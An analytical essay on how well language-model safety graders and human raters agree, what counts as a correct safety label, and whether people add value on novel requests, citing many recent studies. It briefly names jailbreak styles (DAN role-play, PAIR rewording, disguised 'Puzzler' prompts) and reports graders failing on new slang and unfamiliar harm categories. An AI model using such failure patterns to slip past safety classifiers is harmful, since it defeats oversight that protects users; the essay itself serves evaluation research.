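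Several studies have since checked graders against human verdicts on the same responses. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model with an AI security researcher who used the same written instructions. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, had GPT-5-Nano apply a written policy to two large public datasets with existing human labels. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, gave GPT-4o a short general instruction to look for unsafe, illegal or harmful content.

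| Grader | Responses compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 50 on safety | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 93% |
| GPT-5-Nano, first dataset | 16,422 | 92% |
| GPT-5-Nano, second dataset | 11,708 | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 152 | 93% |

The responses differed in difficulty, so these percentages can't be used to rank the graders. The lowest figure is based on one expert's ratings of only 50 responses, so we can't tell whether a second expert would have agreed with the first more often than the grader did. Raw agreement also depends on the proportion of unsafe responses. When most responses are safe, a grader can agree with people fairly often just by calling nearly everything safe. GPT-5-Nano's raw agreement was slightly higher on the second dataset, but its agreement after correction for chance was clearly lower (0.77 compared with 0.84, where 1 is perfect).

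In the GPT-4o check, most disagreements were about responses that the grader had labeled unsafe. Three people each reviewed 76 responses labeled safe and 76 labeled unsafe. On average, they relabeled 9 of the "unsafe" responses as safe, or nearly 12% (the paper prints 11.33%). They relabeled fewer than 2% of the "safe" responses as unsafe. Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that the grader is stricter than people are.

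The three reviewers differed a good deal, however, with one reversing 5 of the 76 "unsafe" verdicts and another reversing 15. All three had also co-written the paper, which used GPT-4o to show that their training method makes models safer, so they had a stake in the outcome. GPT-4o had only a general instruction, so the result applies better to holistic AI raters than to policy-based graders.

A grader can also miss a substantial share of unsafe responses even if reviewers rarely reverse its "safe" verdicts. GPT-4o had labeled half of the responses in the check unsafe, which would be unusual in ordinary use. If a grader with the same reversal rates labeled 900 of 1,000 responses safe and 100 unsafe, people would consider about 16 of the "safe" responses unsafe, along with 88 of the "unsafe" ones. The grader would have missed 16 of 104 unsafe responses, or about 15%.

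GPT-4o-mini erred in the opposite direction. It disagreed with the human labels on 14 of 200 responses, and in 13 of those it passed a response that people considered unsafe. It missed about 12% of the 112 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged only one of the 88 safe ones. The two studies used different instructions, responses and reviewers, so we can't tell which of these made one grader strict and the other lenient. A developer can't assume that graders generally err on the side of caution, and would have to check each new combination of grader and policy.

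None of these studies can show that a grader is better than people, because each defines the human label as the correct answer. A grader that noticed a real danger the reviewers had missed would be marked wrong. At best a grader can match the reviewers, whereas in Burgess's parole study either side could have done better than the other.

The studies do support the practical argument that written policies are easy to change. Under one clause of Sandoval and Topcu's policy, a response that agrees to help with a harmful request is a violation even if it contains nothing harmful. Two of the three safety classifiers they tested had learned only from categories of harmful content. On the first dataset, these classifiers caught violations of this clause about 12 percentage points less often than violations of the kinds they had learned to recognize. A developer whose grader reads the policy can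 add such a clause by writing a sentence. In this test, however, GPT-5-Nano's own reading of the policy determined what counted as a violation.

### People who rank by their own preferences

The closest comparison with people who judge without a policy comes from a survey described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), though it covered more than safety. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of a series of requests by their own preferences. They didn't read the company's Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec.

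People agreed with the grader about 80% of the time, even though OpenAI chose topics on which reasonable people might differ. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. These questions are more about taste and values than fact, so a person who disagrees with the policy hasn't necessarily noticed anything its writers missed.

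The 80% figure may also overstate how well the Model Spec captures what people want. OpenAI points out that the grader had already learned from human preference data and could have used that knowledge wherever the document was vague. Another model might read the same passage differently and agree with people more or less often.

OpenAI used the disagreements between the participants and the grader to revise the Model Spec, not to overrule the grader in particular cases. It looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and adopted some of them after an internal review. Bishop and Trout would likewise use an expert's knowledge to improve a rule. The company tried two ways of finding the patterns. In one, a language model examined the disagreements and tested possible changes automatically. In the other, a researcher read through the responses and formed an overall view. The automatic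 method could handle far more data, but it missed that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the researcher picked up from one conversation.

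## What makes a safety rating correct when no outcome can be checked?

Burgess could check whether his tally or a psychiatrist had been right about a prisoner by seeing whether the man later broke parole. Developers can rarely check a safety rating against an outcome like that. To decide whether a rater or a grader was right about an answer, they have to compare both with some other standard, usually a written policy, the majority view of a group of raters, or an expert's judgment. The choice of standard can determine whether the rater or the grader looks more accurate.

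### Why the harm stays out of sight

When a chatbot explains how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, the developer almost never learns whether the user was a student or a bomb-maker. Even if someone gets hurt, the user might have found the same figure in a library. If the chatbot refuses, nobody can observe what an answer would have led to. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) add that the effects of advice on mental health can take months or years to appear, and that the same response may help one user and harm another for reasons a rater can't see.

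Recht's derivation requires an outcome for every case. A developer who has only labels can use them as the outcomes, but the best procedure is then the one that best predicts the labels, whether or not they track harm.

### When the policy is the answer key

Suppose a written policy gives the wrong verdict on 20 of 1,000 responses because of facts its writers didn't foresee. A grader applies the policy perfectly. A rater disagrees with the grader on 20 responses, of which 15 are real exceptions and 5 are the rater's mistakes.

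| Standard | Grader correct | Rater correct | Override precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harmfulness | 980 | 990 | 75% |
| The written policy | 1,000 | 980 | 0% |

The rater is better than the grader but looks worse when scored against the policy. A perfect rater, who caught all 20 exceptions and made no mistakes, would also score 980, because this standard counts every override as an error.

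Real evaluations come close to this. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader in which one language model argues that a response is unsafe, another defends it, and a third gives a verdict. All three are given extracts from written policies. The researchers compared this grader with others on responses that three people had labeled using a policy from the industry consortium MLCommons. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model matched these labels about 92% of the time. The researchers call this expected, since the model's instructions followed the same policy.

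Suleymanov and colleagues also used their grader to look for errors in older datasets. In one dataset, a chatbot response recommending cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes was labeled "safe". They changed the label to "unsafe" because the policy forbids false information that may cause harm. The correction is sensible, since a patient might rely on this treatment instead of insulin. But an audit like this can't find mistakes in the policy itself, because it only compares labels with the policy.

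A policy doesn't always settle whether a response complies with it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them whether responses by OpenAI's models complied with it. The user requests forced a choice between two values, such as doing as the user asks and giving sound business advice. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different interpretations of the spec.

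The results depended heavily on how they combined the three verdicts. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models behaved most differently from one another, all five models fell short of the document 9.7% of the time if at least two judges had to object to a response, and 49.4% of the time if one objection was enough.

### When most raters decide

Majority voting works well when all raters see the same facts and make independent mistakes. If each of five raters is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. Voting works badly when the right answer depends on a fact that few raters notice. If each of the five has only a 20% chance of spotting the decisive fact in a long conversation, at least one will spot it 67% of the time, but a majority will do so only about 6% of the time. In most cases, then, at least one rater has the right answer but is outvoted, and adding more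 raters makes a correct majority even less likely.

A developer could avoid this by letting raters discuss a case before they vote, because a fact that makes the case exceptional, such as a broken leg, is easy to recognize once someone points it out. Discussion helps less when raters disagree for reasons other than a missed fact.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why raters disagree. Some raters make mistakes, such as judging the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous, as when it bans "offensive language" without specifying whether a teacher may quote it. And some raters have different values, so they disagree about what counts as harm even when the wording is clear. Better training can reduce mistakes and clearer wording can reduce ambiguity, but when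 values differ, someone has to decide whose view should count. Oesterling and colleagues admit that ambiguity and values overlap, since anyone who clarifies a vague rule has to choose between values.

None of the three describes a rater who correctly sees an exception. That rater understands the task and the policy, and may share the policy writers' values, but has noticed a fact the writers didn't plan for. In a spreadsheet of labels, the rater's label looks the same as a mistake.

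### Learning a rater's rules from the labels

Oesterling and colleagues try to tell the sources of disagreement apart with Annotator Policy Models, each a simple model of how one rater, human or machine, decides what is unsafe. To build them, they had GPT-4o go through a large safety dataset and list words and phrases relevant to safety. Merging similar entries left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". A second model marks which concepts occur in each text, about ten on average.

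The researchers then fit a model to one rater's "safe" and "unsafe" labels. One version gives each concept a weight of zero or more and adds up the weights. The other is a list of rules, each a combination of concepts that makes a text unsafe. A text that triggers nothing counts as safe.

As a check, the researchers told GPT-4o to label texts as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. Alice's model relied on drug-related concepts and Bob's on weapon-related ones, as they should have. In another check, the researchers removed the concepts a model relied on from unsafe texts, and the language model that had supplied the labels usually changed its verdict too.

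Oesterling and colleagues report accuracy of over 80% for language-model annotators, but their detailed results range from 71% to 83%, depending on the annotator, dataset and version. The rule lists also flagged only 47% to 78% of the responses that these annotators had called unsafe. For the datasets' original human labels, accuracy was about 90% on one dataset and 76% on the other.

These models resemble Goldberg's models of his judges, but Goldberg could check his against the patients' diagnoses. Oesterling and colleagues have no equivalent to check against, so they have to count any disagreement between a model and its rater as the model's error, even though the rater may have been careless that day.

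The new models also can't represent an excuse, because every concept either counts toward "unsafe" or doesn't count at all. A rater who objects to precise instructions except when someone needs first aid will therefore appear inconsistent. The models are good at finding habits, but they have too little data to learn how a rater reacts to a fact that occurs in a single conversation, like the broken leg.

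### What the human raters disagreed about

Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to data from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). Most rating projects use three to five people per item, but Aroyo and colleagues had 123 people in the United States rate each of 350 conversations in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The raters were balanced by age and ethnicity, and a trust and safety expert supplied a reference label for each conversation. Aroyo and colleagues avoid calling the raters' differences "bias" because that word suggests something to remove.

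They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues' count of 43,050 ratings is 350 times 123, so it includes those 19. If their analysis also included them, a few of the "policies" they recovered may describe raters who weren't reading the conversations.

The comparison of each rater's rules with rules fitted to the expert's labels turned up three patterns:

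- Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely.
- Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user.
- Others objected when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic.

Oesterling and colleagues classify the first pattern as a mistake and the other two as ambiguities in the policy. That seems reasonable, but the labels alone don't prove it. A rater who marks every exchange with a hateful user as unsafe may have misread the instructions, or may think a chatbot shouldn't chat pleasantly with such a person. The researchers acknowledge that their models identify what raters disagree on but don't explain why.

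They also found differences between groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot answered warmly about the wonders of nature, then asked about Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. After Aroyo and colleagues excluded some raters, these groups had only 28 and 27 members, so a few people could have changed either group's majority on one conversation. Still, for most groups, they found rules that picked out conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe.

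Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding such rules to the majority's model so that it flags anything that any group finds harmful. Since the rules can only make a verdict stricter, this would protect minorities from harmful answers but increase over-refusal, which may also affect minorities.

### How much is left to the rater

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measure how often written principles settle a comparison and how often they leave it to the annotator. They took pairs of responses that people had already compared, and asked GPT-4o which response better fitted each of 21 principles, such as "reject cruelty" and "be helpful". It could also answer that neither did. Each pair then falls into one of three classes:

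- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors a response, and none favors the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favor one response and some the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favors either.

Annotators have to use discretion in the last two classes. Conflict occurred in 15% to 20% of pairs. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, crowdworkers facing a conflict sided most readily with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty. They gave little priority to being helpful or protecting free speech, which fits a task about harm.

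Buyl and colleagues call it arbitrary to choose the response that a consensus opposes. The table shows how often each annotator made such a choice.

| Annotator | Anthropic's harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF, a similar dataset |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o appears almost perfect because its choices were compared with its own judgments of which response each principle favored, as Buyl and colleagues point out. The other two models are a fairer comparison. They also departed from the consensus less often than people did, but models trained on similar text may interpret the principles as GPT-4o does.

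"Arbitrary" is also a harsh word for what the crowdworkers did. They had never seen the 21 principles. Anthropic had told them to pick the more harmful response, and the dataset treats the other one as preferred. One principle is enough for a consensus, so if only "be helpful" favored either response, a crowdworker who correctly marked the more helpful response as the more harmful one would count as arbitrary. Some of the 28.9% is surely carelessness, since these crowdworkers often disagreed with Anthropic's own researchers, but the measure doesn't show how much. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) would describe these departures as misreading or ignoring the text, which also assumes that the text was right about the case.

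Buyl and colleagues compare raters with judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. Legal precedents develop slowly, and other courts can review and correct them. A rater records only a label, and training on it can affect a model's responses in millions of conversations.

Asking raters for a written reason would help, although Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often can't report accurately why they decided something. That matters less for exceptions. If a rater writes that children are standing next to the firework, anyone can check whether the conversation mentions them, whatever the rater's real reason was.

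### Agreement varies with the material

The three people who labeled responses for CourtGuard used the same policy throughout, but their agreement varied widely with the kind of attack that produced the responses. Four of the nine sets show the range.

| Set of responses | All raters agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzler (hints at a harmful topic without naming it) | 64% | 0.475 |
| DAN (tells the model to play an unrestricted character) | 92% | 0.527 |
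| PAIR (a second model keeps rewording the request) | 93% | 0.893 |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 100% | 1.000 |

Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If nearly all responses get the same label, raters would agree most of the time by chance, and a handful of disagreements lowers kappa sharply. This explains the odd result for DAN, whose two figures are consistent only if about 94% of the labels were the same. *SpecEval*, a 2025 study of whether models follow their developers' written rules, similarly attributes its low kappas to the fact that most responses complied. The Puzzler labels were much more evenly divided, so the low kappa there reflects real disagreement about more than a third of the responses.

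The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because kappa is undefined when every item gets the same label, as *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) notes about its own ratings. On the Alpaca set, several graders were 100% accurate without identifying any unsafe responses, so there can't have been any. Another set with a kappa of 1 seems to have contained only unsafe responses. Suleymanov and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.786 over the nine sets, which falls to about 0.72 without these two.

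The overall agreement figure for a rating project is therefore a poor guide to how well raters agree on any particular kind of request. Raters may agree almost perfectly on blunt attacks but split on veiled ones, and the majority label is least trustworthy as a standard for veiled attacks.

### Would experts be a better standard?

Experts can settle some questions that crowdworkers can't. A chemist can say whether a set of instructions would work, and a doctor whether a dose is dangerous. For the CourtGuard study, a legal expert reviewed 33 of the system's verdicts on privacy and copyright and agreed with 31 of them (93.9%). But the expert was also shown the system's reasoning, which may have persuaded them to accept some verdicts they wouldn't have reached independently.

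Experts who judge independently may not agree. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate, on eight factors and with shared instructions, 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if the ratings differ mainly because the responses differ, and near 0 if they differ mainly because of the rater or chance. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40.

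The three raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could be fatal, and least about attention-deficit disorder. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasized the person's culture. These priorities led them to rate identical responses differently, with average differences of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

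Averaging the ratings wouldn't solve this. If one psychiatrist gives a response 5 and another gives it 1, both for principled reasons, neither would defend a 3. If the disagreement were random, the average of enough psychiatrists would approach the right answer, much as the average of Goldberg's 29 judges beat the typical judge. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common each approach is, but their disagreement shows that professional training and a shared rubric don't guarantee a usable standard.

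Expertise also does not guarantee a good forecast of harm. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide only slightly better than chance, even though they had met the patients.

### Rulings and observed harm

A developer can also ask the policy's authors to discuss disputed cases and then rule on them. They should answer separately what the policy requires and whether that result would be right. The first answer can show that the rater or the grader misread the policy. The second lets the developer count a justified override as correct, which scoring against the policy rules out. The researchers who evaluated OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards answered something like the first question when they decided what response each test request should get.

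The authors shouldn't know which verdict came from a person and which from the grader, since they may want to defend a grader that applies their own text. They should also review some cases where the two agreed, or they would never find the mistakes that both make. Even a careful ruling is an opinion about harm. It can establish that an emergency described by a user would justify an exception, but not that the emergency was real.

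Observed harm is the only standard that resembles Burgess's, and developers can sometimes get partial evidence of it. They can run a suspicious program on an isolated computer and see whether it destroys files. This test can show that an answer could do damage, but not that anyone would use it that way. Reports from victims and police can show that someone did, but they are rare and incomplete. If one answer in 100,000 of some kind leads to an injury, and investigators trace one injury in ten back to the chatbot, a developer would see about one case per million answers. That may be enough to prove that a policy has a gap, but it is far too few cases to score individual raters.

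Injuries traced to a chatbot also reveal mainly one kind of error, ratings that were too lenient. When someone is hurt by following a chatbot's instructions, the case may end up in a police file or a lawsuit, but harm caused by a chatbot's refusal to help seldom does. A developer that corrected its ratings only from documented injuries would keep making them stricter.

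## Do holistic raters add value mainly on novel requests?

No study seems to have tested this directly. The argument in favor is that a written policy should fail most often on requests its writers didn't anticipate, so a person free to ignore it can correct the most mistakes there. This assumes that people judge such requests well and that someone can identify them in advance, and there are reasons to doubt both. In the closest experiment, people corrected many errors by AI judges, but some of the clearest examples involved ordinary household dangers.

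### Three kinds of novelty

A policy can leave out a whole topic. Suppose a company's policy covers weapons, drugs, fraud and self-harm, but not driving, and a user asks how to fool the camera in a car that checks whether the driver is watching the road. A grader following the policy has to pass a helpful answer by default or apply a clause meant for something else. A holistic rater can consider the danger directly, including what happens if the driver falls asleep.

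Other requests are broken-leg cases, which fall under a clause but contain a fact that reverses its verdict. For example, the policy might forbid a chatbot to state toxic doses of medicines because some people who ask want to harm themselves or others. A parent whose toddler has just swallowed some painkillers then asks what dose is dangerous. A polite refusal would score well under the policy but could delay treatment. A rater would probably prefer an answer that tells the parent to call a poison center or an ambulance at once. Whether the answer should also state the dose is debatable, because a parent who underestimates how much the child swallowed might then decide not to call.

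A fact can also turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. People have good reasons to ask when a neighbor is usually at home, and a policy might allow a chatbot to help. But suppose the user mentioned a restraining order earlier in the conversation and now wants the neighbor's daily routine. A rater who notices the order still has to work out whom it protects. If it protects the neighbor, the answer could help a stalker, but if it protects the user, they may only want to avoid running into the neighbor.

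Finally, a request can be unlike the grader's training data, for instance because it uses slang coined later. The policy may still cover it, since a clause against selling drugs applies whatever the seller calls them. The request may be just as unfamiliar to the rater as to the grader.

A developer can write a clause for a missing topic or define a slang word, but nobody can list in advance every fact that could decide a case. The argument for human raters is therefore strongest for requests that depend on such facts, like the ones about the toddler and the neighbor.

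### The case for the claim

Suppose a grader is wrong about 2,000 exceptions in 10,000 requests and right about the rest, so that it is 80% accurate. A rater who catches 90% of the exceptions corrects 1,800 errors. If the rater also wrongly overrides 5% of the other 8,000 verdicts, that adds 400 errors, and the final accuracy is

(8,000 − 400 + 1,800) / 10,000 = 94%

A rater with the same error rates lowered accuracy from 99% to 95% in the earlier example, where 100 requests in 10,000 were exceptions. The rater is right about equally often in both examples, so the difference in results comes from how often the grader is wrong. With these error rates, letting the rater override the grader improves accuracy if exceptions make up more than about 5.3% of the requests that the rater sees.

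Whether raters add value therefore depends on which requests they review. Suppose 500 of a day's 10,000 requests are novel, and the grader is wrong about 20% of the novel requests and 1% of the familiar ones. A rater who reviews only the novel requests corrects 90 errors and adds 20, while one who reviews only the familiar requests corrects about 86 and adds about 470. On these numbers, raters should review only the novel requests.

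The calculation assumes that the rater is as good on novel requests as on familiar ones. If the rater instead catches 60% of the grader's errors on novel requests and wrongly overrides 20% of its correct verdicts, review corrects 60 errors and adds 80. The 20% share of exceptions is also invented. Nobody has published the real share for a safety policy, and it would vary with how well the policy was written.

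### What a rater can add to the same text

A safety rater rarely has private information like the news of the professor's broken leg, since the grader usually receives the same conversation. Alur and colleagues point out that an expert can also add value by using a decision rule that the available algorithms can't reproduce. A safety rater would have to draw such a rule from background knowledge or values.

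Background knowledge could help in the toddler case. A rater who has cared for small children knows that they swallow things and that parents panic, and may find the parent's story more believable than a grader would. A rater's values are harder to count as an advantage. If a rater passes an answer because they think adults should be free to take risks, and the people who wrote the policy disagree, the rater hasn't found an exception to the policy.

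Unlike an actuarial table, a language-model grader also reads the sentence about the toddler. If it still rewards a refusal, that may be because its instructions forbid stating toxic doses without exception, rather than because it overlooked the child. A developer could tell it to report any case where following the policy would defeat the policy's purpose. That would give it some of the freedom that makes holistic raters attractive, and some of the risk of false exceptions.

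People may have little to add on more ordinary material. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compares how two language models and three human annotators scored the severity of 80 examples from 1 to 5. For chatbots' final responses, the models' scores correlated .82 with the people's scores, while the people's scores correlated .78 with one another. The models therefore agreed with the people at least as closely as the people agreed among themselves. This is one small sample, and agreement doesn't prove that anyone was right, but the result fits the idea that raters are most useful outside routine cases.

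### Graders and new slang

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as safety graders on material chosen to be new to them. Human writers produced 194 English requests that mentioned slang or events from after July 2024, near the end of many of the models' training data. They wrote each request so that nobody could judge its safety without knowing the new term. One term was "Bombakhalas", which the writers explained as something crazy that is about to finish.

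Each grader judged the requests twice, once without help and once with a short human-written explanation of the term. The explanations raised the F1 score by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. Some smaller models caught up with much stronger ones, though one model did slightly worse with the explanations. When the researchers attached explanations of the wrong terms, the graders mostly ignored them.

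So people do know things that graders don't, but the result suggests that raters could use that knowledge more efficiently by writing down what the slang means than by overriding verdicts. An explanation may help the grader with every later request that uses the slang, while an override corrects only one verdict. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary raters would have beaten the graders, because the writers had picked the terms themselves, and a rater who had never heard of "Bombakhalas" would have needed the explanation too.

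Explanations helped much less with 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which required local knowledge. Alloula and colleagues think most of the graders already had that knowledge. A local expert may therefore add less than expected, unless the local fact is also recent.

### Graders and changed policies

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) criticizes most benchmarks for using a single fixed policy. Such benchmarks can't test whether a grader would follow a different one. Alloula and colleagues tested this by rewriting the policy. One version treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sex as unsafe. The other treated any mention of five sensitive topics as unsafe, including requests for self-harm support resources. On the multilingual requests, the graders changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than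 15%.

The graders were also about as accurate with no policy as with the original one. They seem to have relied mostly on a sense of harm learned in training. When the researchers kept the same definitions but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2, the graders changed their verdicts more than twice as often. They could evidently understand the new rules, but the safety labels made them more likely to judge by the old ones.

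This complicates the contrast between a rigid grader and a flexible person. A grader that only partly follows its policy might handle the toddler case well, because its general concept of harm includes emergencies. The same grader might fail to enforce a clause that the developer added last week, even on a familiar topic. A person who had read the new clause might enforce it better, but would then be applying the policy rather than rating holistically, and a holistic rater who hadn't read it wouldn't help.

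Other results are more favorable to graders. Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the safety policies in their courtroom-style grader with rules about vandalism on Wikipedia. Without retraining, it classified 90% of 100 edits correctly, compared with about half for guessing. The two findings are compatible because a rule about vandalism doesn't conflict with anything a model has learned about harm. Alloula and colleagues found something similar when they told their graders that only ball sports were unsafe. Most handled texts about sports well, but several kept flagging harmful text unrelated to sports.

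Specialized graders seem to do worse on new categories than general-purpose models. *SafeVision* (2025) tested models on images from eight categories missing from its own training dataset, including gambling, guns and cults. Each model received a written policy and four text examples. Two existing models built to screen images did much worse than general models such as GPT-4o. Training on written policies doesn't necessarily fix this. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding policies to a small grader's training raised its score from 64.78 to 70.26 on a benchmark whose policies came from the same domain, but hardly changed its scores on two others.

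Sandoval and Topcu simulated the arrival of new kinds of harm by adding ten categories to the traffic of the safety classifier Llama-Guard-3. The classifier missed between 10.5% and 40.9% of unsafe material, depending on the category, but never blocked more than 7% of harmless material. The researchers had withheld these categories from a correction system they built around the classifier, not from the classifier's original training, so the errors don't measure the effect of novelty alone. *Poly-Guard* (2025) also finds large differences between risk categories, all of which come from platforms' official policies, so a grader can be weak even on a topic that its policy covers explicitly.

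None of these studies tested both raters and the graders on the same novel items. People or another model supplied the correct answers, so the results show where graders fail but not whether a typical rater would have done better.

### Practice and agreement

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that whether professional intuition deserves trust depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had an opportunity to learn its regularities. Safety raters have little opportunity to learn because they almost never find out what happened after an answer. On novel requests they haven't even seen similar cases, so their intuition should be weakest there.

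But a request can be new to the policy and familiar to the rater from experience outside rating. A nurse who rates answers part-time may have treated dozens of poisoned children and learned what happened to them. Her judgment about the toddler meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, though she learned nothing relevant from rating. Nobody has comparable experience with a new kind of computer attack. If raters do have an advantage on novel requests, it should be largest where the policy's writers overlooked something that many people, or a particular specialist, already know well.

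The best evidence on difficult requests comes from AIMS, a dataset that Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) describe in *Paved with True Intents*. They trained three small classifiers on an existing collection of safety prompts, averaged the classifiers' predictions, and kept prompts with an estimated probability of harm between 35% and 65%. (Because they selected prompts by uncertainty, the classifiers may have been right about many of them, although an appendix describes the prompts as a strong safety classifier's errors.) About 70% of the selected prompts were adversarial, meaning they used tricks such as role-play to disguise what the user wanted.

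Six university students read the prompts without the chatbot's responses and had no information that the classifiers lacked. For each prompt, they wrote one sentence on what the user was trying to achieve and rated the harm on a four-point scale. In one prompt, the user told the chatbot to play a sharpshooter called Raven in a lawless future, then asked for tips on hitting targets in a video game. The annotator described the intent as getting aiming tips for a game and rated the prompt completely safe.

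On 225 prompts that more than one student rated, the students agreed moderately about whether the prompt was harmful (kappa of 0.55). This is consistent with raters agreeing less about hard cases, but AIMS contains no easy prompts for comparison. The raters who applied Sparrow's specific rules reached about the same level of agreement on conversations that nobody had selected for difficulty.

The students' work was still useful. Ferrao and colleagues trained otherwise identical classifiers on the same prompts with different labels. The average F1 score on held-out tests was 0.800 with the collection's original labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 with the students' labels and their descriptions of intent. Adding the descriptions improved the classifier about as much as replacing the original labels did. Like Einhorn's pathologists, the students seem to have contributed observations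 that a model could combine.

The gains are small, and ambiguous prompts aren't necessarily novel. Every prompt came from an existing dataset with a standard list of harms, which the students also received. The sharpshooter prompt is confusing, but any policy that covers violence already implies the right answer. AIMS supports using people on hard requests, but that is only part of the claim about novel requests.

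### Where people corrected AI judges

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) asked 416 people to judge 3,957 items, including questions about deception, bias and dangerous actions. Three people judged each item without help, and the researchers used the most common answer as the human answer. The human answer was right on 62.5% of items, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. Only the human answer was right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet's was right on 15.5%.

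When people and Sonnet disagreed and exactly one of them was right, it was the people about 45% of the time, so always overriding Sonnet would have been slightly worse than never overriding it. But someone who always knew which side to believe would have reached 78% accuracy, so the people had a lot to contribute.

Their corrections weren't spread evenly. In one task, the judge decided whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. Among instructions that named specific objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. People also wrongly refused 15 safe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused 1 that people accepted. Altogether, people were right in 49 of these 66 disagreements (74%). Against Google's Gemini 3 Flash, they were right in 33 of 55 (60%).

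In another task, people and Sonnet classified whether an AI assistant's final message was deceptive. In a set of scenarios about insider trading, Sonnet wrongly labeled the message deceptive in 31 cases that people classified correctly. People made that mistake in only 2 cases that Sonnet classified correctly, but they missed 4 deceptions that Sonnet detected.

These examples count against the claim that holistic raters add value mainly on novel requests. The dangers of household objects are familiar, and the insider-trading cases look like one mistake that Sonnet made repeatedly. People can evidently add value on familiar requests when a grader has a systematic fault. Once a developer notices such a fault, changing the grader's instructions may remove it, so this value might not last.

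Only a few of the items resemble ratings of a chatbot's harmlessness, and the researchers didn't sort them by novelty. They also chose datasets on which models did poorly, to leave room for improvement. People would have less to correct if the grader had a good policy and easier requests.

### Recognizing a novel request

Even if raters are good at novel requests, someone has to notice that a request is novel before sending it to them. One obvious method is to send them the requests the grader is unsure about. Shi and colleagues tried many versions of this, using signals such as a model's stated confidence and how often it repeated the same answer. Across 260 combinations, even the best method for each was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always relying on whichever side was more accurate.

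A model's confidence is a poor guide to which cases are exceptions, because the model can be confidently wrong. Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 unsafe robot tasks that people judged correctly. We should expect this in a broken-leg case, since the decisive fact doesn't affect the rule's estimate. The AIMS prompts came from cases where the classifiers were unsure, so selecting prompts this way could miss many real exceptions.

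Shi and colleagues also had a language model read each question and decide, using patterns from an earlier study, whether a person or an AI should answer it. This did about as well as always using the AI, so the earlier patterns evidently did not carry over to the new tasks.

A grader could instead report why it is unsure. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes a content moderation system that separates missing evidence, such as an absent transcript, from gaps in the policy, such as an edge case that the guidelines don't cover. A moderation team could then look for the missing transcript or ask a person to judge the edge case. But the system would still have to detect a problem, which is difficult when a clause in the policy seems to apply perfectly.

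Sandoval and Topcu detect novelty in the traffic as a whole. Their monitor estimates how likely each of the classifier's verdicts is to be right and raises an alarm if low estimates become more common. It detected all ten new categories, typically when the new material had reached about 11.5% of traffic. The alarm could warn a developer that many users have found a new trick, but one unusual request, such as from a parent whose toddler has been poisoned, would not set it off.

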